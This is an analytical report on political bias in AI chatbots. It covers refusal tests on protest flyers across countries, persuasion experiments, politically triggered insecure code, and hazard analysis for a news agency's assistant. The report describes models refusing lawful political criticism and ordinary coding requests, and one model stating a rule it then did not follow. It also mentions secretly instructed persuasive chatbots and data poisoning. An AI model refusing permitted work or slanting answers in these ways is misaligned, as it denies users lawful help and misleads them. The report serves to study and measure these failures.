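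The Oversight Board tested such requests in March 2026. It chose five jurisdictions that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). In each, the targets were a named leader, a high office, an institution such as the House of Lords, and the government in general. The researchers put seven requests about each target to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, five times each. They wrote in English from an Australian internet address and switched off the hosting companies' extra filters. Of 14,000 requests, 476 failed for technical reasons. Software classified the 13,524 answers, and its classifications matched those of human reviewers on 97% of a sample of 390.

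The main finding comes from two of the seven requests, for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. On average, the models refused 14% of these requests about permissive governments and 34% about restrictive ones. Calvert highlights the 45% rate for China. After allowing for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets, the Board estimates that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive governments. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 27.

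The average also conceals large differences, as the refusal rates of eight of the ten models show:

| Model | Permissive governments | Restrictive governments |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

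GPT-5.2 nearly passes the test of equal treatment for the two groups, but it still refuses almost a quarter of requests for lawful political criticism. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast pass both tests.

According to the Board's list of versions, the model it calls Claude Sonnet 4 is Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's test, that model scored 94% for even-handedness and refused only 3% of requests. The two tests used different tasks and system prompts, so their refusal rates aren't directly comparable. But a good score on American politics evidently doesn't guarantee equal treatment of foreign leaders.

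The models gave many reasons for refusing. Claude Opus 4 wrote that protest material could put people at risk or inflame tensions. DeepSeek-V3 cited Saudi law and norms against interfering in sovereign states, and Llama 4 Maverick often wrote only that it couldn't help. The models did not follow some of the rules they stated. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to write a flyer against Turkey's president, explaining that "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country", but it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump.

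For the other five requests, refusal rates hardly depended on the type of government. Models refused to give an opinion 41% of the time for both types, and refused more than 90% of requests involving violence. When they gave opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments, but also more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive countries. Of the 232 answers that advised against protest in restrictive countries, 57% mentioned risk, compared with 12% of the 145 such answers about permissive countries. Concern for the user's safety may therefore explain many of these answers better than approval of the government. That explanation is less likely for DeepSeek-V3, whose 60 opinions about China's authorities were all favourable.

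The Board says it cannot determine the cause, and that biases in the training text, post-training and company policy are all possible. *An Export We Don't Want*, by Board member Suzor, adds that many of the effects could come from inadequate checks by the companies, without any deliberate censorship. The results for Taiwan also suggest that restrictive laws aren't the whole explanation. Taiwan protects political speech, but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten jurisdictions. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests for flyers and limericks about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive governments.

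The Board stresses that it used few prompts. Its flyer request places the protest in the country concerned and doesn't mention Australia, so a model could reasonably assume that people would hand out the flyer in Bangkok, where doing so might put them in prison. The Board warns that models may refuse to help a demonstrator in Brisbane who wants to criticise China, but it didn't test a request that mentioned Brisbane. Models generally refused limericks less often than flyers, which is consistent with some of them reacting to the danger of a protest. A tester could separate concern for safety from deference to foreign law by requesting the same flyer for protests in Bangkok and in Brisbane.

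Osmonbekov reports that Meta declined to comment on the findings and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond. Meta created and funds the Board, which says that the company had no part in the research. The Board asked 16 government agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain whether they had tried to influence chatbots' answers. Asare-Kyei (2026) reports in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* that 15 replied but none provided the information. Many said that they had no such records or policy. The Board classed none of these five countries as restrictive, so the replies are not evidence about pressure from China or Thailand.

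A company that operates in Thailand may have to obey Thai law whatever standard it prefers. Social media companies sometimes block a post only in the country that forbids it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rules for its models' behaviour, limits what local versions may change but makes an exception for legal compliance. OpenAI promises that ChatGPT will tell the user when it leaves something out for legal reasons, what kind of information is missing and why. This wouldn't satisfy the human rights standard, but the user would at least know that a law had shaped the answer. The promise covers OpenAI's own consumer products, but not everything other companies build on its models.

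### What facts can and can't settle

Facts can settle whether a model refuses more often for Xi Jinping than for Donald Trump, whether Thai law applies to a user in Brisbane, and whether a claim about Xinjiang is true. A survey can establish what most people in a country think, if they can answer without fear, but not whether a model should agree with them. Two people can accept the same survey figures on how people in Turkey view calls for violent protest, yet disagree about whether an assistant there should reflect the majority view or defend free speech.

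Many political questions mix the two kinds of dispute. Whether China is a democracy depends partly on how the country chooses its leaders, which is a matter of record, and partly on what "democracy" should mean. A good answer could describe the elections, give the usual definition, and explain how the Communist Party uses the term. It could be the same in Chinese and English, and would leave readers to judge the definitions. But it would have to put one definition first. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* argues that complete neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, but that a model can be more or less neutral. This is a good reason to measure how far an answer departs from a stated standard instead of labelling it biased or unbiased.

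Evidence can also change what people think a model ought to do. If most refusals about the Thai king came from a safety rule that ignores where the user is, few people would defend them as respect for Thai law. If many users in Thailand didn't know they could go to prison for a flyer, the case for a warning would be stronger.

Researchers must choose a standard and can state which one they used. Ozerov names the Western liberal democrat as his standard. A Chinese official could accept every fact in the same answers and still score them differently.

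## Whether the bias does harm outside political questions

A biased answer about Xinjiang does little harm if few people ask about the region and those who do can see the bias. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, make a similar argument about persuasion in general. They argue that political conversations with chatbots are rare and that people partly notice when a chatbot argues for one side. But *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, warns that political bias can affect seemingly unrelated tasks such as programming, where few people would look for it. As a mild example, some models use official Chinese terms for Taiwan in routine tasks.

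To demonstrate harm, a study would have to show that someone was left worse off, for instance because thieves broke into a website through a flaw caused by political bias. Most studies show only that a model's output changes, so any resulting harm is conjecture. The persuasion experiments go a step further by measuring changes in people.

### How much chatbot use is political

Estimates of the share of Claude conversations that are political differ more than tenfold, depending on what counts as politics. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* uses data that Anthropic released on conversations in April and May 2026. About 0.5% of American conversations were mainly about politics and public records, a subject that ranked 66th of 189, level with home furnishing. Only 3% of these political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. Velez and colleagues cite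 a later Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations from late September, in which 0.51% were about elections and voting and 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues.

These shares rise sharply around an election. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of American conversations on Election Day touched on politics, and more than 5% concerned elections or voting. Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in contests that get little press coverage, such as judicial races.

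In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) found political content in 3.9% of 4.30 million public conversations from 2023 to 2025. Zu defined political content broadly and counted complaints to public agencies as political. The share varied several-fold between platforms and world regions.

None of these figures is specifically for questions about foreign governments. The closest is from a chatbot platform that Velez and colleagues built for their experiment, where 0.7% of conversations were about the war in Iran. But ChatGPT received 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, according to an OpenAI figure cited by Zu, so even if only one in a thousand concerned a foreign government, that would be 18 million a week.

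People ask language models for help with ordinary tasks far more often than they ask about politics. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports OpenAI data in which practical advice made up 28.1% of requests, writing 21% and coding help 4.6%. Health is the largest subject in Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, at one in ten of 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations. If political requests made up 0.5% of the total and a bias affected half of them, it would affect 0.25% of all requests. A bias that affected only 1.2% of writing requests would reach as many. But most of these data describe Americans, and they reveal little about people who write in Chinese, the language in which most studies find models more favourable to China.

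### Whether slanted answers change people's minds

The largest experiments test chatbots that researchers have instructed to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Post-training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing the prompt made them up to 27% more persuasive. These methods also made the models' claims less accurate. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), people whom a chatbot tried to persuade to sign a real petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it than people who discussed a neutral topic with a chatbot.

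These effects on real people are large, but the researchers made sure that the conversations took place. Velez and colleagues tested something closer to a hidden bias. They had 3,160 registered voters in three American states use a general-purpose chatbot for four weeks, then divided them into groups for another eight. One group's chatbot was then secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. By the end, this group's views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale.

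Another group used an unmodified chatbot for the eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved their views by 0.36 standard deviations. When the researchers treated support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a vote, the open conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points. The hidden persuasion shifted it by about 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

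Part of the difference is that 40% of the people with the biased chatbot never encountered its argument, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. The secret instructions raised the share of people who had at least one slanted conversation by 51 percentage points. If the instructions worked only through those conversations, the effect on the people they reached was

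0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

standard deviations, still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The remaining difference may come from the amount of argument. The sentences about basic income came to about 54 words in a typical slanted conversation, compared with 212 in an open one.

Bias about countries could have a larger effect than the bias in this experiment, because a user who asks about Xi Jinping has already raised the subject and the whole answer may lean one way. But nobody has told the model to change that user's mind, which could make the effect smaller. The effect of one such answer is probably well below 0.36, but this is conjecture, because none of these experiments measured how the ordinary gap between a model's Chinese and English answers affects readers.

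Users also notice a slant only to some extent. People with the biased chatbot rated it just 0.12 points higher for bias on a five-point scale than the control group did, and were slightly less willing to keep using it. A slant in emphasis is harder to spot. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans asked ChatGPT election questions with its memory of earlier conversations on and off. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, apparently through what they emphasised. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation.

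Prompt language can have a similar effect on subjects that hardly seem political. *Same question, different history* (2026) found that the inventor a model credited depended on the language of the question, and that nothing in the answer indicated this. A Russian speaker may well want to hear about the radio pioneer Alexander Popov, but if the answer leaves out a rival claimant, the reader can't tell from it that there is one.

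A chatbot's slant can also spread through text it helps people write. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) had 11,091 readers rate political paragraphs that 2,939 people had written with and without AI help. It tries to reduce distortions from this help, including changes in the stance readers attribute to the writer. The study concerns AI writing help in general, so it doesn't show that the resulting text favours particular countries.

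### Politically sensitive words in coding requests

CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download, 50 programming tasks in areas such as databases and cryptography. The system prompt mentioned a client irrelevant to the task, such as an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike sent each task five times with each of 121 combinations of such details, for a total of 30,250 requests. A model judge scored the security of the code from 1 to 5. A human checked 85 answers and found that the judge was 91% accurate in identifying vulnerable code.

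The share of vulnerable code rose from 19% with no such details in the prompt to 27.2% when the prompt mentioned the Tibetan control system. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is about 43%, or 8 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, while Western models almost always wrote it. In some of these cases, DeepSeek-R1 had already drafted a detailed plan in its written reasoning before it refused. CrowdStrike ran the model without outside filters, so the refusals must have come from the model itself.

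In a follow-up, the company put several sensitive terms into one longer request for a web application about Uyghurs. The model built a working application that never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the page for managing users' accounts. The model did better when asked for a football fan club's website.

The refusals are strong evidence that a political association can affect ordinary work, but the evidence on vulnerable code is weaker. Each combination produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 answers. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers, chance alone would produce an increase this large in about one combination in 70, or one or two of the roughly 120 combinations. CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code, but it gives a rate for only one combination. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party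 Line*, suspects that the company picked out its most extreme results.

News reports from two months earlier give slightly different figures from CrowdStrike's research. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* gives a baseline of about 23%, and Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* gives a rate of 42.1% for a project of the terrorist group Islamic State. Western governments oppose Islamic State too, so the model may write worse code for any client that it associates with wrongdoing. This fits CrowdStrike's explanation. The company thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training on the official line taught the model to link words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that this link also affected the code it wrote. CrowdStrike acknowledges that it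 lacks the information to confirm this.

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a LessWrong post by gersonkroiz, describes an attempt with a collaborator to repeat the experiment, which found no noticeable difference between sensitive and neutral prompts. gersonkroiz collected 100 answers for each of two sensitive terms and a control. A test of that size would miss a rise from 19% to 27% about seven times in ten. The judge also rated 85% of the code in the control condition vulnerable, which left little room for an increase. The pair had no background in security and had to guess some details of the original method, so their result doesn't refute CrowdStrike's finding, which still lacks independent support.

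The baselines of 19% and 85% are far apart. In *Broken by Default* (2026), about 65% of the code from five other models was vulnerable, and explicit instructions to write secure code reduced this only to 61%. Such rates depend heavily on the tasks and the judge, so only comparisons within one experiment mean much.

Nationality alone seems to matter less than politically sensitive groups do. Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, had two American models write more than 35,000 programs for users with different nationalities, genders and levels of experience. When prompts described the user, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for correct programs fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points, while the score of an open model from OpenAI rose. Security flaws followed no systematic pattern. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability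 Operators* (2026) tested 29 models on logic problems about people whose names came from seven nationality groups. For 23 of the models, accuracy with each group's names was within 4.7 points of accuracy with letters instead of names. One small DeepSeek model was an exception, mainly because it often refused to answer, including 46% of the problems with Indian names and 87% of those with Japanese names.

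CrowdStrike reports no break-in or other damage from politically biased code, yet others have described its findings as if the harm were established. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an entry in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents, classes the experiment as an incident because of "indirect harm". Its explanation is only that such code could cause injury or disruption if someone used it. Although the experiment does not show that anyone planned the flaws, FDD (2025) connects the findings with foreign influence and cyber espionage, and Uren quotes a congressman who took them as proof that the Communist Party will use any tool against the United States.

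The OECD's monitor also counts the Oversight Board's tests of protest flyers as an incident. The AI-generated explanation in the OECD's *AI Chatbots Amplify Government Censorship, Restricting Global Free Expression* calls the harm "realized and ongoing". That claim is better supported here, because a user who is refused a lawful flyer immediately loses something. But testers made these requests, and not every model refused. The loss would be greater for someone whose employer or school provides only one chatbot.

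### Advice and help that involve other countries

Governments and companies could also get slanted advice. Qwen favored China in invented disputes, and Kimi included official Chinese messages in an answer about Australia, but it is conjecture that an official has made a worse decision because of such output.

Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, tested whether models help some nationalities more than others. Their requests came from users who wanted to gain power or take it from someone else, in settings such as work, government and diplomacy. They put about 20,700 requests to each of 24 models, half of them American and half Chinese. In one part of the test they swapped the nationalities of the user and the person or group the request was aimed at, then counted the requests for which the model's decision changed:

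D = (b − c) / (b + c)

Here b is the number of answers that became refusals and c is the number of refusals that became answers. If 60 answers become refusals and 40 refusals become answers, D is 0.2. On requests that would shift power between the American and Chinese sides, the average model's D was 0.14 further from zero than chance would explain. The researchers detected no such bias on requests that shifted no power.

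The bias mostly went against the United States. When a user wanted to weaken a target without gaining anything, the odds of refusal were 17% lower if the target was on the American side than on the Chinese side. But the raw refusal rates for the two sides never differed by more than 1.7 percentage points. Chinese and American models were biased in the same direction, which is evidence against a simple preference for the developer's own country. Refusal is a coarse measure, because a model could help users against either side but give one group worse advice. Users also asked for help with a goal they had already chosen, which is different from asking what a government should do.

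### Safeguards in different languages

Language can also affect safety on subjects unrelated to governments. If a model refuses dangerous requests less reliably in Swahili than in English, its Swahili-speaking users and the people around them have less protection. Martorell and colleagues translated 768 requests from English into seven languages, including Chinese, Hindi and Swahili. Individual models refused much more often in some languages than in others, but the pattern differed from model to model and largely cancelled out when averaged across models, so a company that uses a single model can't rely on the average. The researchers excluded two models from this comparison because their Swahili was so poor.

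A lower refusal rate in this test doesn't always mean weaker safeguards, because many of the requests were harmless, such as those for help with gaining power at nobody's expense. *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, from the industry group MLCommons, measures dangerous answers directly. Its trial version in simplified Chinese covers 12 hazards, including violent crime and self-harm. Of 15 anonymous systems, 3 scored "very good", 10 "good" and 2 "fair". Both systems with extra protections, such as filters, scored "very good", compared with only one of the 13 without them.

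These grades can't show whether the same models are safer in English, even if an English test used the same scale. A system is graded "good" if its rate of dangerous answers is between 0.5 and 1.5 times that of a reference system. Suppose the reference system gives dangerous answers to 4% of requests in English and 8% in Chinese. A model with the same rates would be graded "good" in both languages, even though it gave dangerous answers twice as often in Chinese.

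## The bias as a hazard in a larger system

In December 1999 NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander just before it was due to touch down. Investigators concluded that sensors in its legs had probably given a brief signal as the legs unfolded, and that the software had registered this as contact with the ground and shut off the engines about 40 metres up. No part was broken, since the sensors behaved as engineers knew they might and the software followed its specification.

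Context-dependent bias can arise in the same way, with every part of the system working as intended. A newspaper prints what its government requires, a company collects publicly available text, training software fits a model to predict that text accurately, and an editor approves a draft that contains no factual errors. Readers in one language still get a government's account of events.

Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), an older safety method, is poorly suited to this kind of bias. Analysts list how each part of a system could fail, score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores. A slanted draft scored 6, 5 and 8 would get 240 out of 1,000. But analysts have to identify a failure before they can score it, and a collector that gathers all public text is working correctly.

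System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is based on the premise that harm occurs when no controller keeps a system within safe limits, whether or not a part breaks. A controller can be a person, an organisation or a program, as long as it acts on something and gets feedback about the result. STPA suits a bias that may be unintentional, because analysts use it to identify who could have prevented the harm and what they would have needed to know.

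### Four steps for a news agency's assistant

A hypothetical international news agency sells short background passages to newspapers. Its AI assistant drafts them in English, Chinese and Thai, and an editor for each language approves them.

The first step is to name the losses and hazards. Four losses will do here:

- L1: readers come to believe something false or one-sided about a public matter.
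- L2: someone goes to prison because of what the agency published.
- L3: readers in one country never learn of a criticism that readers elsewhere can see.
- L4: client newspapers stop trusting the agency.

The STPA handbook, which Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, quotes, defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. Chinese press control isn't a hazard in this sense, since the agency can't change it. It belongs to the conditions. The agency's own hazards are these:

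- H1: a draft states one government's claim as fact (L1, L4).
- H2: drafts of the same story differ in substance between languages, and nobody at the agency knows (L1, L3, L4).
- H3: a draft omits an important fact that is in the agency's archive (L1, L3).
- H4: a Thai draft contains a passage that could lead to prosecution, and the editor gets no warning (L2).

An editor may catch any of these on a quiet afternoon, but the hazard becomes a loss at three in the morning, with one person on duty and clients whose websites publish automatically.

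The second step is to map who controls what, and how each controller finds out what its actions have done.

| Controller | Acts on | Means of control | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | Media | Scripts, licences, prosecutions | What the media print |
| Media | Text collectors | Publication, paywalls, opt-outs | Almost none |
| Text collectors | The developer's data | Choice of sites, filters | Requests from developers |
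| Regulator | Developer | Approval tests, purchasing rules, penalties | Test results, audits |
| Developer | Model | Data selection, post-training | Benchmarks, complaints |
| Agency | Assistant | Choice of model, system prompt | Editors' and clients' reports |
| Editor | Draft | Approval, correction, rejection | The draft in one language |
| Reader | Agency | Complaints, cancellation | The published text in one language |

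The last two rows show a gap, because the editor and the reader each see only one language and no one receives the information that would reveal H2. Better editors wouldn't help, since an editor could make no mistakes and still miss it.

In the third step the analyst takes each control action and asks how it could be unsafe. STPA distinguishes four types:

- The action is missing. The agency publishes a story about a government without comparing the three drafts.
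- The action itself causes the hazard. To sound local, the agency instructs the assistant to use the terms that official sources in each country use, and the Chinese drafts adopt the government's vocabulary for Taiwan.
- The timing or order is wrong. The agency switches to a new model before anyone has tested it in Thai.
- The action lasts too long or stops too soon. During a week of protests the agency stops the assistant from mentioning criticism of the Thai monarchy, and the block is still there a year later.

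Three of these four are choices that a careful manager might make for good reasons.

The fourth step is to work out how such actions come about. One possible cause is the training text. The Chinese government scripts articles about a political campaign, newspapers print them, and other sites copy the phrases. Judging by Waight and colleagues' counts, a developer who blocks known government and news sites still collects most of this wording. When prompted in Chinese, the model then draws on it and drafts a description of the campaign in official terms. The Chinese editor has read those terms thousands of times and takes them for ordinary news style. The English editor approves a less enthusiastic draft, and neither editor has made a mistake under the agency's rules.

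Caution can also cause the bias. Thai law punishes insults to the king, so an American developer trains its model to avoid material that could put users at risk. When a court convicts an activist, the assistant's English draft includes what the activist said about the monarchy, but its Thai draft gives only the charge and the sentence. The Thai editor, who would face prosecution for adding the words, leaves the draft alone. Thai readers don't know what is missing, so they don't complain. The agency takes this as a sign of quality and gives the assistant more work.

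Comparing the drafts just before publication could catch bias from either path, whereas removing scripted news from the training data or changing the safety training would each address only one. The method's main practical advantage is that an agency can stop a bias from reaching readers without knowing whether the training text or post-training caused it.

### From hazards to testable constraints

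To get a constraint, the analyst turns a hazard round. H2 becomes the requirement that drafts must not differ in substance between languages unless an editor has approved the difference. To test this, the agency can take past stories, list the important facts in each, and check which facts every draft contains. Totals aren't enough. If a story has ten important facts and two drafts contain seven each, they may share as few as four, since 7 + 7 − 10 = 4. With K_E and K_T as the sets of facts in the English and Thai drafts, the quantity to count is

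D = |K_E ∪ K_T| − |K_E ∩ K_T|

or the number of facts that appear in only one of them. Here D could be anything from 0 to 6, although both drafts score 70%.

Like any comparison between languages, this test misses a slant that all three share. Four further constraints cover other cases:

- A draft must attribute every claim that rests only on a government's word. The tester supplies stories with a single official source and counts the claims that lack attribution.
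- If only the country in a story changes, the assistant must be equally willing to report criticism. The tester swaps the names.
- When the assistant leaves something out because of legal risk, it must tell the editor. The tester uses stories that contain such material.
- No new model or system prompt may go into use before it has passed in all three languages. An auditor can check this from the agency's records without reading a single draft.

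### What published analyses have found

The closest published case is a study of a text-to-image product for artists. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied both FMEA and STPA to the product, after workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who build or evaluate such systems. They listed 22 unsafe control actions in the preparation of training data alone and linked each to a hazard: poor images, harmful content or a narrow range of people and subjects. One filter was meant to remove text that wasn't in English. With both methods, they found that it might also discard new English words from particular social groups, so that the product could not interpret what members of those groups wrote.

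STPA also revealed that the ethics team might send its requirements to the product team too late for anyone to build them in, a risk that a check of the filter would have missed. The only trace of such a delay in the finished model is a missing safeguard, so an outsider who tests only the model can't discover the delay.

The researchers worked out these possible failures from public documents and interviews, and did not observe them in a company. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis, and nobody on the team had ten years' experience in safety engineering. A professional analysis would take longer and might produce a different list.

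To reduce this labour, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, had GPT-4o help analyse an assistant that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, and merged the hazards into 50. Listing the hazards cost less than two dollars. Their first remedy was a screen for monitoring the system, but they found that nothing ensured anyone would look at it or keep responding after too many alerts.

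Some of the 50 hazards are doubtful. For example, the lack of a central monitoring screen is a missing control rather than a dangerous state. A more serious problem for this subject is that if language models lean towards the values of a few societies, a model that proposes what people stand to lose may lean the same way. The losses listed for hikers included lack of personalisation, which may not occur to users everywhere. An agency that used a model to draft its list would need people in Bangkok and Beijing to write their own lists first.

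The evidence that STPA prevents failures comes mainly from outside research on political bias. Mylius describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. Doing the analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Mylius also studied a company whose AI agent might leak its code, and concluded that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss. The text-to-image and hiking studies did not measure whether a product improved afterwards.

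People who would have to do this work liked its structure but doubted that their employers would allow it. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 30 practitioners at six companies who deal with social and ethical risks. They pointed out that companies reward product teams for launching products, and that an analysis that delays a launch counts against the team. These were first impressions, formed after an introduction of about five minutes to each method. The practitioners also asked how anyone could analyse a general-purpose language model with no fixed use. The news agency can do it because it knows its languages, readers and editors. The developer knows none of these, so its analysis has to rely on assumptions that may be wrong in Thailand.

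### Bias as tampering by a supplier

American security officials instead ask whether a hostile state can influence the same system through a supplier. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint investigation of Chinese models in American companies. Its precedent is Huawei, whose network equipment a House committee warned about in 2012. Small carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

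The committees consider models harder to deal with than radio equipment. Anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose internal numbers are public), adapt it, rename it and put it into another product without disclosing its origin. The threat includes dependence on a foreign supplier, security weaknesses, and the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained the model. The last of these is context-dependent bias. The committees write only about models from China, but the description also fits American models in a Thai newsroom.

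From a security perspective, an attacker can compromise the agency's assistant by planting text for collectors to find (data poisoning), altering the model's weights, or tampering with the software that runs it. According to Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance*, the U.S. National Security Agency counts training data as part of the supply chain, alongside software and hardware.

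The main official measurements come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. CAISI's duties include looking for "malign foreign influence" in the AI systems of America's adversaries. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that three DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as four American models. The underlying rates are fairly low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* puts the rate for DeepSeek V3.1 at 5% of answers in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

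CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found that its answers agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions by then, so these figures can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. The gap between languages was large in both tests, which matters to an agency that publishes in Chinese and English.

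Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, which argues for restrictions on Chinese models, states that CAISI has found ideological alignment deepening with every new model, in Mandarin, English and other languages. CAISI's results don't support this. Kimi K2 Thinking was about as censored in Chinese as an earlier DeepSeek model, and CAISI called it relatively uncensored in the other three languages. The three newer assessments can't show a trend because none of them reports a test of political narratives. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro for capability and cost, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers capability, hacking and safeguards, and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking.

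CAISI also has an interest in the outcome. It works to advance American leadership in AI, and the Commerce Secretary presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". That doesn't make the numbers wrong, and independent researchers have found similar differences. But the published results count only one government's narratives, so they can't show how often any model, Chinese or American, repeats misleading American narratives. Just Security proposes a standard that would include "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary", but a model that favoured the United States just as strongly would pass.

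### When there is no attacker

The security frame fits the Pravda network fairly well, if its purpose is to influence chatbots. It fits China's scripted press much less well, because officials wrote those articles for newspaper readers and nobody tricked developers into collecting them. Security checks look for signs of interference, such as a file that has changed since its release, an untrustworthy supplier, or a site that belongs to a known propagandist. The agency could download an American model, confirm that nothing in it has changed since the developer released it, and still get official phrases in its Chinese drafts.

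The American models repeated some of the Party's narratives, at a rate of 2% to 3%, though no one supposes that OpenAI or Anthropic works for Beijing. A rule that excluded models by country of origin would have let these models through, along with the OpenAI image model that Ozerov found using official terms for Taiwan.

*DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, alleges intent, describing a model that "covertly censors and manipulates information pursuant to Chinese law". The law exists, but complying with a published regulation is different from running a covert operation against foreign users, and the difference affects the remedy. Sanctions might deter a company from deliberately planting bias in its model, but they can't prevent bias that the model picks up from statistical patterns in Chinese web text.

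The security frame is still useful to the agency. If the agency buys its assistant from a vendor, it may not know which model it is using or when the vendor has replaced it. The House committees group some of their recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running". For the agency, this means it must be able to name the model and version behind every draft, which it needs to trace a bias even if there was no attack.

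### Bias as an effect on people's rights

The human-rights frame starts with the people affected and applies even when there is no attacker. The 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights ask companies to carry out due diligence, which means identifying their actual and potential effects on people's rights, acting on what they find, tracking whether their actions worked, and reporting on them. A company that has caused or contributed to a harm should also help to remedy it. For the agency, this would mean asking Thai readers and reporters what they need, testing the Thai drafts, and publishing a correction if a background passage left out what an activist had said.

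This frame covers cases that the security frame leaves out. When an American model declines to criticise the Thai king, as some did in the Oversight Board's tests, someone may have lost access to lawful political speech even though no adversary has interfered with an American supply chain. The Guiding Principles also help set priorities, which STPA leaves open because it doesn't estimate likelihoods. Companies following them deal first with the most severe effects, judged by how grave they are, how many people they affect and whether they can be undone. By that measure, a reporter's imprisonment (L2) comes before a missing paragraph (L3), which the agency can print the next day.

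Harm is harder to remedy when it is spread thinly across many people. If 100,000 readers each get a slightly slanted account of a trade dispute, it is doubtful that anyone's rights have been violated, and no reader has a complaint worth pursuing. Responsibility is just as spread out, because the collector, the developer and the agency can each argue that they only passed on what they received. Drawing the control structure helps because it shows what each of them could have done and known.

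Companies seem to use this frame less than other frames. The practitioners Rismani and colleagues studied more often defined risk as harm to users or a breach of the company's own principles, though many thought human rights were a useful basis for judging systems that operate across cultures.

### When the parties disagree about what counts as a loss

STPA works back from losses, and in aviation everyone agrees that a crash is one. Here the parties don't agree. An analyst who asked them all might get this:

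| Proposed loss | Who would count it | Who would not |
|---|---|---|
| Readers believe something false | Everyone, at least in public | Nobody openly |
| A nation's image suffers | China's regulator | The agency |
| A rival state's account passes for neutral fact | Security officials in either country | Officials of the state whose account it is |
| Thai readers never see criticism of the king | Rights groups, some Thai readers | Thai prosecutors |
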